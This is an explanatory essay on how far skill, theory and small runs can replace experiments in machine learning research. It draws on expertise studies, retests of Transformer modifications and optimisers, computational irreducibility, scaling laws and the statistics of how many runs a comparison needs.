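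The memory researchers' experiments were also larger, so they may not have used less data. An experiment that varies two things, each at two levels, needs four groups of people, and one that varies three needs eight. At those sizes, 2.8 large experiments would need about 22 groups and 4.8 small ones about 19. Each group corresponds to a training run in machine learning, where the comparison of six schedules at six peak learning rates could count as one experiment or as 36. A researcher who combines many comparisons into one large experiment can finish in fewer rounds without using less compute.

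Schunn and Anderson describe two earlier studies that also show how much knowledge of a field matters. Schraagen (1993) asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Those from other fields worked as systematically as the specialists, and their designs were logical but often unlikely to work in practice. Voss and colleagues (1983) asked chemists and students how to increase crop production in the Soviet Union, and the chemists approached the problem no differently from the students. King (2011) summarises another study, in which students and more expert groups experimented in much the same way, but the students' lack of knowledge made it harder for them to develop and test models.

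An AI system with excellent general research skills but no experience with a new kind of model might resemble the professors from other fields. It would design sound experiments but might still need almost as many.

### Surprises at the edge of knowledge

In both the toy task and the memory task, much of the relevant knowledge already existed. Half of the students who listed rules for the RPT key thought of the right one before running any experiments. Schunn and Anderson chose a question that memory researchers hadn't settled, but they built the simulator to agree roughly with published findings, so a memory researcher could predict some of its results from experiments others had already run. Researchers at the edge of a field have fewer such results to rely on.

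To study expert scientists, Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 of these meetings, which covered 165 experiments and 417 results. Of these results, 223 (53%) contradicted the scientists' expectations.

The scientists initially blamed an error in the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 surprises. They followed up 154 with further experiments, and 84 of those occurred again. They then offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of the 84 and a methodological one for the other 33.

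A simple calculation shows why repeating a surprising experiment is worthwhile even for an expert. Suppose a third of surprises are real and always recur, and the rest are mistakes, a third of which also recur. Then about 56% of surprises recur, and recurrence raises the chance that a surprise is real from 33% to 60%. These assumptions roughly reproduce the laboratories' figures, in which 55% of the surprises that scientists followed up recurred and 61% of those led to a theoretical explanation, although the explanations may not have been correct.

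Biologists may skip experiments with obvious results, so the high rate of surprises doesn't mean they are bad at predicting results. The observations show that expert biologists still needed experiments, and that many experiments led to others. But they include no novices, so they can't show whether less skilled scientists would have needed more experiments to make the same discoveries.

Prior beliefs can also make people need more evidence. Fugelsang and colleagues showed 32 participants the results of a drug trial, ten patients at a time, and asked how likely it was that a red pill caused happiness. Participants who had read that the pill had no plausible way of affecting mood gave less weight to strong evidence that it worked. This effect was clear after 10, 20 and 30 patients but no longer statistically significant after 40. Such caution leads to fewer experiments when the belief is right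 and more when it is wrong, as in the example of the 64 recipes.

### When an expert's guess can replace a run

Experts can sometimes tell what a test will show before the result comes back. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Questioning them about particular cases revealed a range of warning signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

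Gary Klein spent much of his career studying successes like this, while Daniel Kahneman mostly studied the mistakes in people's intuition. They expected to disagree, but concluded that an intuitive judgement deserves trust only if the environment is predictable and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities. *Expertise* gives chess and poker as examples of regular environments and the stock market as an irregular one. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that learning from experience also requires immediate and accurate feedback.

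Confidence in an intuition doesn't make it accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Scientific training doesn't prevent such errors. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various psychological experiments needed. Those who relied on intuition made poor choices, even though they knew how to calculate the answer. A machine learning researcher who decides by intuition how many seeds to run could make the same mistake.

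Machine learning meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions best when runs are small and familiar. These runs can finish within hours, and their loss is often precise enough to show whether a change helped. Someone who trains similar models every week can probably learn to recognise a learning rate that is too high.

Large training runs give researchers much poorer feedback. If a final run takes three months, a researcher can watch at most four consecutive runs a year. A company will also rarely train a second model of that size just to test whether a rejected recipe would have been better. So a researcher can gain years of experience and great confidence without learning which ideas work at that scale.

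Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that strong players take about ten years to learn them. A researcher who studied ten training results every working day would take about 20 years to see 50,000, and many of the early results would be out of date by then. An AI system could study that many recorded results much faster.

Researchers who skip experiments also lose some feedback, because they may never learn that an idea they rejected would have worked. A laboratory could reduce this problem by testing a small random sample of the ideas its researchers expect to fail. If they give each of 50 sampled ideas a 10% chance of success, about five should work. If 15 work, the researchers have been far too confident that ideas would fail, and they should run more of the experiments they now skip.

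## Why do many machine learning researchers say the experiment must be run?

A researcher can try to predict the result of a training run from an explanation of why the method should work, other people's published results, or smaller runs. The strongest argument for running the experiment anyway is that each of these has misled good researchers about important methods. In Davidson's note for Forethought, an imaginary sceptic says more bluntly that machine learning is empirical and nobody can work out by reasoning alone what will succeed. The sceptic accepts that better researchers would waste fewer runs, but argues that they would still need the remaining ones, however intelligent they were.

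### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and it published the results a year later. The researchers imagined their company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its compute would keep growing at the recent rate. Most of the five thought the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on progress. One said experiments already had to queue for compute.

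The table breaks down Forethought's overall estimate of 2 to 20 times faster progress. It converts the individual answers, which covered periods from 3 to 60 years of normal progress, into multiples of the current pace. It also shows how much each researcher expected two specific improvements to speed up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
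|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | about 3× | less than from fixing all bugs (1.5–2×) | more than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3–10× | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

The disagreement over experimental design greatly affects estimates of how much compute is needed. Suppose experiments use 80% of a developer's compute and all the time saved is chip time. A 15% speed-up would then reduce total compute to 90% of its original level, and a fivefold speed-up would reduce it to 36%.

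One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it. People learn which ideas work from measured results. If chance decided many of those results, thinking harder about them can't recover the missing information. One suggestion in favor of large gains was that AI systems could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

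Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fast progress, which makes their agreement about compute stronger evidence. But the copies in the scenario are only as skilled as the people they replace, so the estimates mostly concern a company that can do far more thinking rather than one with more skilled researchers.

### The right method for the wrong reason

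Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, became a standard method before anyone understood why it worked. A neural network consists of layers, each of which passes numbers to the next, and training usually processes examples in small batches. For each number x, batch normalisation calculates the mean μ and standard deviation s over the batch, and replaces x with

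y = γ(x − μ)/s + β,

where training adjusts γ and β. Networks with this step train faster and more reliably. Ioffe and Szegedy thought they knew why. Whenever training changes one layer, the inputs to the next layer shift, so that layer has to keep adjusting to a moving target. They called this *internal covariate shift* and designed batch normalisation to reduce it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by putting the shift back. They trained an image classifier with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalisation step, changing the noise's distribution throughout training. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the unnormalised one.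 When they added the same noise to the unnormalised network, it failed to train.

They also measured the shift directly. For each layer they calculated the gradient, which the training procedure uses to change the parameters, before and after updating the earlier layers. Batch normalisation should have made the two gradients more alike, but they were no more alike than in the unnormalised network, and sometimes less.

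Santurkar and colleagues propose that batch normalisation instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer step, which allows higher learning rates. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another possible reason, that the method separates the length of a set of weights from its direction.

Researchers were right to trust their experiments over the original explanation. Theory still helped, though, because a mistaken one had led Ioffe and Szegedy to a very good experiment. The smoothing explanation also held up when Santurkar and colleagues tried three other kinds of normalisation. All three smoothed the loss and trained about as well, although they didn't stabilise the inputs.

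### Published improvements that disappeared

Researchers have published many modifications to the Transformer, the design used by almost all language models. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested many of them at Google under the same conditions. Only 15 of the 51 variants in the main results reached a lower final loss than the baseline, a model with 223 million parameters. The variants that helped most usually made minor changes, used more parameters or computation, or were developed in the codebase the team used for the tests.

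The team checked for its own mistakes by asking the inventors of 12 techniques to review its code, and all six who replied said it was correct. It also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and neither matched the baseline. Other variants might have improved if tuned individually, but Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful modification shouldn't depend much on tuning.

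A researcher who predicted that every variant would fail to lower the loss would have been right about 36 of the 51, but it was hard to predict which 15 would succeed. Those 15 included SwiGLU and GeGLU, two versions of a small component that Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the retest, had described in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Shazeer offered no explanation for their success, jokingly attributing it to "divine benevolence", and there was little theory that could explain it.

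In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton argues that general methods that benefit from more compute, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. People sometimes cite the essay in support of running experiments, but Sutton is comparing kinds of AI system and doesn't claim that researchers can't predict the results of training. A researcher who accepts the lesson could even use it to skip an experiment on a component that depends on hand-coded knowledge, expecting a more general method to beat it.

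Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They tested 19 modifications, though they count 20 methods by including the unmodified baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, six modifications scored better than the baseline on a set of 12 language tests by more than twice the run-to-run variation, and six scored worse by more than the same margin. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two improvements remained significant. Even the stronger of these, Softpick, is less certain than this suggests, because a test based on three runs each of Softpick and the baseline gives a p-value of 0.0053, which wouldn't be significant after the same correction.

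These results support the interviewee's point about noise. The baseline's average score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points across seeds. If a researcher tried 19 useless changes once each, the best one would typically appear to gain about 0.4 points by chance. Four of the six apparent improvements were only 0.4 to 0.5 points. A researcher would need about 35 runs of each version, or roughly 9,000 chip-hours, for a real gain of 0.1 points to be twice its standard error.

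A better researcher might find a less noisy measurement, as Magnusson and colleagues did by recording the probability of the right answer. The loss also usually varies little between seeds, but it can be a poor guide to test scores. One modification that Zhao and colleagues tested raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points.

### A twofold gain that became 10%

AdamW has long been the standard optimiser (the procedure for updating a model's parameters), but many papers claim that newer optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size, they fitted a scaling law relating AdamW's loss to the number of training tokens, and used it to calculate how many tokens AdamW would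 need to match another optimiser's loss. If AdamW needs 1.4 times as many tokens as the other optimiser, that optimiser has a speed-up of 1.4.

Many of the larger claimed speed-ups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a small model, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned all the optimisers carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. The optimisers' ranking could also change late in training as the learning rate fell, so a researcher who stopped the runs early might have picked the wrong one.

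One of the fastest optimizers was Muon, which treats each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every parameter separately. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters.

That prediction depended on how settings were chosen for larger models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the settings as models grew, using rules derived partly from theory. Muon's speed-up stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but vanished quickly when they used the wrong rules. Small tuning mistakes matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

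Several members of the original team then found another remedy. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) held the overall size of each weight matrix constant, an idea motivated by earlier theory, and got a gain of 20–30% at 1.2 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this was a single pair of runs with hand-chosen settings, so it is weak evidence about larger models. Theory helped both teams decide what to try, but they still had to train models to find out whether it worked.

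### When size changes the answer

Small runs can mislead because a method's value sometimes depends on the size of the model. A researcher in Forethought's interviews said two methods can fail in small models but work in large ones. One was generative adversarial networks, in which two networks learn by competing. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The researcher thought it might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both examples are the researcher's opinions rather than results from a controlled test.

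Zhao and colleagues found that results from smaller models did not always hold for larger ones. HybridNorm was one of their two significant improvements at 1.2 billion parameters, but it made training break down at 3 billion under the same recipe. A combination of two other modifications ranked first among the larger models, although it had looked no better than the baseline in the smaller ones.

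The amount of training data can also reverse a result. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 600 models, then trained them further on a narrower task (fine-tuning). Muon consistently gave a lower loss before fine-tuning. The team then compared the fine-tuned models on how well they had learned the new task and how much they had forgotten. Muon's models did better if they had originally trained on little data, but AdamW's did better if they had originally trained on a lot.

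On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for models with 600 million. Someone who tested the smaller models at 20 tokens per parameter would have wrongly chosen Muon for the larger ones. Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on how far the right answer stands out from the wrong ones, but they prove it only for one update of a much simpler model.

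Results from much larger models are also mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models trained with Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon clearly beat AdamW in training with very large batches, including on a model with 72 billion parameters. But for image generators with up to 15 billion parameters, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that Muon's extra computation partly or fully cancelled its advantage. The models improved more per step with Muon but reached the same intermediate losses sooner with AdamW.

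Researchers can sometimes predict a reversal from small runs. Suppose the part of the loss that compute can reduce is C^−0.05 for an old method and 1.1 × C^−0.06 for a new one, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's. The new method starts 10% worse and overtakes the old one only at C = 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. But the gap shrinks to about 5% by C = 100, so a researcher with precise measurements could predict the crossing. This won't work if small models can't do the task at all. An apparent trend can also come from the settings, as the 7-billion-parameter prediction for Muon shows.

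### Does progress depend on the largest experiments?

If methods can fail at large size, the most important experiments may be those close in size to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on models of a given ability, but not more experiments of this size. Davidson objects that if these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past ten years. In that time, he says, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near their size.

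Davidson gives no figures, but the effect could be strong. For example, if the largest run grew fourfold each year while the world's compute doubled, the number of possible experiments at 1% of the largest run's size would halve every year. After ten years it would have fallen about a thousandfold. Steady progress over that period would be hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments.

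The world total may be the wrong number to count, though. Davidson also describes near-frontier experiments as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute. By that definition, a laboratory can always run 100 of them, so the number hasn't fallen. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that OpenAI could still afford large experiments in 2024. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute other than final runs, while GPT-4.5's final run cost roughly $400 million. The $4.5 billion could have paid for about 11 runs of that size, or 1,100 runs a hundredth as large.

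More or better researchers could also have made up for having fewer large experiments. Steady progress would then hide a growing shortage of these experiments. Final training runs also provide some of the missing evidence, as DeepSeek-V3's did for training with 8-bit numbers.

Davidson's reply is therefore good evidence against a strict link between progress and the number of near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't show that companies could manage without any. Researchers may be able to extrapolate from small runs for many methods, as he suggests, but for HybridNorm, extrapolating even from a model 2.5 times smaller led to the wrong conclusion.

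### No theory yet, or no possible theory?

The histories of batch normalisation, the Transformer and optimisers show that researchers had no theory good enough to replace these experiments, but not that such a theory is impossible. In 2025, Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, and this seemed inherent to larger models. Within a year, two teams had used ideas from theory to recover much of the lost advantage.

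HybridNorm's failure also looks more predictable than it first seems. All three runs failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500, with the same pattern of growing variation inside the network. If only one seed had failed, nobody could have predicted the result from the recipe alone. Theorists had already described this weakness in deep networks that normalise after a layer's computation instead of before it. Zhao and colleagues couldn't have used that theory to work out at what size the problem would appear, but a better theory might predict such a regular failure. Because a list of surprises only shows what researchers don't know today, the empiricists would need an argument about the limits of prediction itself to show that no theory could predict a training run.

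## What limits the prediction of a training run?

The best-known argument that some processes are inherently hard to predict comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Astronomers can use a formula to find where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years, without following its motion day by day. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that many processes have no such formula, and that nobody can find their outcome with much less work than carrying out every step. He calls this property *computational irreducibility* and connects it to machine learning in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* If the results of training were irreducible, even a perfect theorist would have to run the experiment or do an equivalent amount of arithmetic some other way.

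### A simple rule with no known shortcut

Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30, a cellular automaton. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except one, which is black, and each row determines the row below. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell below takes the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour.

Much of the resulting pattern looks random. The obvious way to find the middle cell of row n is to compute every cell it depends on, which takes about n² steps. Wolfram looked for a shortcut for a long time and made little progress. This doesn't prove that none exists, and in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) he offered a prize for settling whether the task needs at least about n steps.

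Yet the proportion of black cells in the middle column seems easy to predict. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. That is about 25,000 more than half, which is unremarkable, since the number of heads in a billion fair coin tosses typically differs from half by about 16,000. Someone who can't predict the colour of a distant cell can still expect that, among a million distant cells, about half are black, although nobody has proved this either.

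*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld) looked for such predictable summaries in all 256 automata of the same simple type. It grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and searched for a rule that predicts some property of each block. Rule 146, for example, looks random cell by cell, but a block of three cells is entirely black three steps later only if that block and the blocks on both sides are entirely black now. A block will therefore be entirely black after 3t steps only if it and the t blocks on each side all start entirely black, which can be checked without simulating the steps in between.

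Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was one of the 16 failures, possibly because they lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Some of the summaries are useless. The best one for rule 110, which is provably irreducible, tracks a five-cell pattern that can't appear after the first row. An irreducible process can therefore have predictable features, but they may not be the ones that matter. In machine learning, the features that matter are mainly the final loss and test scores.

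### The exact path of the weights

There is probably no general shortcut for predicting the exact path of a model's weights during training. Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) showed in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* that ordinary training can imitate any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory. They used weights of +1 and −1 to stand for true and false, and chose training examples so that a few updates acted like a logic gate. Repeating these examples made the weights carry out a program. Even predicting whether the first weight will ever become positive is therefore as hard as a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

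The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, so the difficulty doesn't come from size. But it concerns the worst case, where the data is designed to make prediction hard. Training on text from the web might be much more predictable. Even in some of these artificial examples, the weights settle close to a point that a researcher can find by solving an ordinary optimisation problem. Chatziafratis and colleagues describe training in which the weights seem to have almost settled, but their small remaining movements are extremely complicated.

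Real training is also very sensitive to small changes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting parameters can make two networks' outputs differ as much as using different seeds would, although this depends on how long training lasts. Fixing the seed doesn't always make runs identical either. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports considerable differences between runs with the same seed on a task in which a program learns to play Go. One cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

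A researcher who wanted the final weights would therefore need to reproduce the rounding as well as the equations. Fortunately, the average path can be much simpler. Consider a model with one weight w and a loss of ½hw², where h measures how steep the valley is. A training step with learning rate η changes the weight to

w ← (1 − ηh)w.

If ηh = 1.9, the weight changes sign at every step and its magnitude shrinks by 10%. The weight jumps from one side of the valley to the other, but its average position stays near the bottom.

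*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) extends this idea to neural networks. For each optimiser it derives a "central flow", an equation for the path averaged over the oscillations. These equations accurately predict long stretches of training in small networks, which is evidence that theory can describe the average path without predicting every oscillation. They don't yet save experiments, because solving them takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks and datasets. The predictions are also less accurate at high learning rates and, generally, for cross-entropy, the type of loss that language models use.

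### Settings at the edge of failure

In the one-weight example, a researcher can predict exactly which learning rates work. Training converges if η is below 2/h and diverges if it is above. For neural networks, the boundary between convergence and divergence can be far more complicated.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the boundary between learning rates that make the loss diverge and those that don't, for a network with 272 parameters. He varied two learning rates, one for each layer, and trained the network for 500 steps at each point on a grid of nearly 17 million. He then zoomed in on the boundary with grids of the same size, doubling the magnification about 50 times, and kept finding new detail. The boundary was fractal in all six of his set-ups, including one with random batches of data. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes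 similar boundaries in transformers.

Knowing the settings more precisely helps less when the boundary is fractal. If D is the boundary's fractal dimension, the share of settings within a distance ε of it is roughly proportional to ε^(2−D). For a smooth curve, D is 1, so ten times the precision leaves a tenth as many cases in doubt. Sohl-Dickstein measured dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98. At 1.55, ten times the precision reduces the number of cases in doubt only by a factor of 2.8, and at 1.98 by about 5%.

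Fractal trainability boundaries can arise without any deep property of neural networks. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produces them by adding small ripples to a simple loss function. The boundaries become fractal only when the ripples are large enough to give the loss extra hills and valleys.

These results matter because, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, the best settings are often near the edge of instability. But researchers can usually avoid the boundary by choosing slightly safer settings, without knowing its exact shape. Sohl-Dickstein also picked the regions to map by hand. Training only the final layer of his network would give equations with an exact solution and no fractal.

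A wider range of hyperparameters seems to work well in larger models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the choices came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of getting that close at least once with the smaller model and about a 73% chance with the larger one. The final loss can therefore be fairly predictable over a wide range of settings, even though the edge of that range is chaotic.

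### Predicting loss from smaller runs

The most useful evidence for predictability comes from scaling laws. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from far smaller runs. Researchers assumed that loss would keep following the same curve as compute increased, so they didn't need to forecast the weights.

Later work shows how much care this takes. Lourie and colleagues fitted the common formula

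L(p, d) = E + A/p^a + B/d^b,

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no scaling law at all. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are so sensitive to their settings that a badly tuned one can hide the pattern.

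This helps explain why other researchers had found small models unreliable. It also means a skilled researcher who could guess good settings would save compute by needing far fewer than 256 runs per size. Even the full search uses relatively little compute. When data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

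Predictions become much less reliable further from the data. Suppose two researchers fit these curves, where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's:

L₁ = 2 + 2C^−0.1 and L₂ = 1.5 + 2.5C^−0.076.

Between C = 1 and C = 100, the curves differ by at most about 0.3%. At C = 1,000,000 they differ by about 5%, several times the 0.77% gain from the learning-rate schedule that Bergsma and colleagues tested. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit with independent samples of runs, their estimates of E also varied widely.

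Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether transformers should normalise before or after each layer's main computation. The field had taken nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on normalising before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with 1,535 small runs, which together took about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. But their answer depended partly on the assumption that both designs had the same E. When each design had its own E, the fitted curves eventually crossed and normalising after won. The small runs gave strong evidence about models of similar size, but the claim about much larger ones still depended on the researchers' judgement.

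### From loss to test scores

Loss matters to users mainly because it affects what a model can do, but test scores are harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores stayed flat, got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly or varied too much to show a clear curve.

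Some sudden jumps in a model's score come from how the test counts right answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently, gets about 1% of the answers right. At 90% per token it gets 12%, and at 98% it gets 67%. The underlying ability improves steadily, and a researcher who recorded the accuracy for each token could predict the jump. According to Lourie, Hu and Cho, though, other jumps remain hard to predict even with better measurements.

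Predictions also depend on the details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss can also change which training dataset looks better. For CoQA, a reading test, one dataset looked better when researchers measured loss on web text, and the other did when they measured it on code.

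Lourie, Hu and Cho say that improved methods might overcome these difficulties. Loss is already a better guide when the training data stays the same. They cite earlier evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes or designs differ. A researcher comparing two architectures could then choose the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without predicting test scores. A researcher choosing between datasets can't rely on this, so data choices are likely to need more experiments than architecture choices.

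### How much results vary between runs

Individual runs would still differ even if a formula predicted the average result perfectly. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured the sources of this variance in five tasks, including image classification and language understanding. They trained each model 200 times for each source of randomness, varying only that source.

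The largest source of variance was the choice of examples for the training and test sets. The random starting parameters usually contributed less than half as much. The order of the training examples contributed about the same as the starting parameters, and so did repeating the search for good hyperparameters, so two teams can get different results from the same method because they tuned it separately.

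Researchers who only change the random starting parameters therefore see just part of the variation. Averaging more of these runs soon stops helping, because they share the same data and settings. If V is the variance of one result and ρ is the correlation between results, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

If the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.5, the average of any number of them is no more precise than the average of two independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found roughly this limit in the task where changing the starting parameters helped most. They recommend varying as many sources of variation as possible.

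Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed. For the longest training, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Some seeds scored above 95%, but their advantage almost disappeared on new images. When he split the test images in half, the best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

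Most of this variation therefore came from the limited test set rather than from real differences between the networks. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller, a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. Runs did differ in real quality when the learning rate was very high, when the models were tested on a different kind of data, and when the model was BERT-Large, an older language model whose fine-tuning was unstable.

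For newer language models, how noisy the results are depends on what is measured. Bergsma and colleagues found that loss differed very little between five seeds. When Zhao and colleagues retested transformer modifications, the average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which is larger than many useful improvements.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains n copies of an old recipe and n copies of a new one, with different seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and δ the true gain. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

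SE = σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5% level, the researcher accepts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing this test, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. So δ must equal 2.80 × SE, which gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 16(σ/δ)².

The table applies the formula with the more precise factor of 15.7. Its last column gives the chance that the better recipe wins if the researcher trains each only once.

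| True gain | Runs of each recipe | Better recipe wins a single comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 92% |
| σ | 16 | 76% |
| σ/2 | 63 | 64% |
| σ/10 | 1,570 | 53% |

With very few runs, the true requirement is slightly higher because the researcher also has to estimate σ. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, so even a researcher who never makes a mistake needs a great many runs to confirm a small improvement.

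The earlier estimates of how many runs comparisons like this need required only that the true gain be twice its standard error. With that many runs, a researcher would miss the gain about half the time. Detecting a gain of 0.1 points in Zhao and colleagues' average score with 80% reliability would take about 70 runs of each version, compared with the earlier estimate of 35.

Many published comparisons use far fewer runs. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and wrongly accepted about 10% of useless ones. They also found that a typical published improvement was about 2σ, large enough to confirm with four runs of each method. But researchers are more likely to publish lucky results, so the real gains are probably smaller.

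### What skill can do about noise

A skilled researcher can often reduce the noise before paying for more runs. One way is to give both recipes the same seed and data, so that some of the random effects cancel. If paired results have a correlation of ρ, the requirement falls to

n ≈ 16(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)².

With ρ = 0.75 and δ = σ, four pairs are enough instead of 16. But chaos limits how much pairing helps. If a one-bit change can make two runs differ as much as two seeds would, then changing the recipe may leave little correlation between paired runs beyond what comes from the shared data.

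Better measurements can save even more. In Jordan's experiment, detecting a true gain of 0.05 points with the original test set would take about 140 runs of each recipe. A test set large enough to leave only the real differences between networks would reduce that to seven runs. Testing a finished model on more images takes much less compute than training another model.

Researchers can also test several changes at once. Suppose testing one change takes 126 runs, with the change switched on in half of them. The same 126 runs can test five changes if each is on in half the runs and the combinations are balanced. This works when the effects are roughly additive. If two changes interfere with each other, the researcher has to notice that and run further tests.

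Knowledge from earlier work can replace some of the runs. A researcher might have a prior for the gain with a standard deviation of σ/2, where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. The measured difference from eight runs of each recipe has the same standard error, so the prior gets as much weight as those 16 runs. A badly chosen prior gets the same weight and pulls the estimate away from the true gain.

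Good judgement about which ideas to test also makes the results more trustworthy. Suppose one in ten of the ideas a researcher tests helps and the rest have no effect. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, about 78% of the apparent improvements will be real. If half the ideas help, 97% will be real. A less skilled researcher would need to repeat more experiments to be equally sure.

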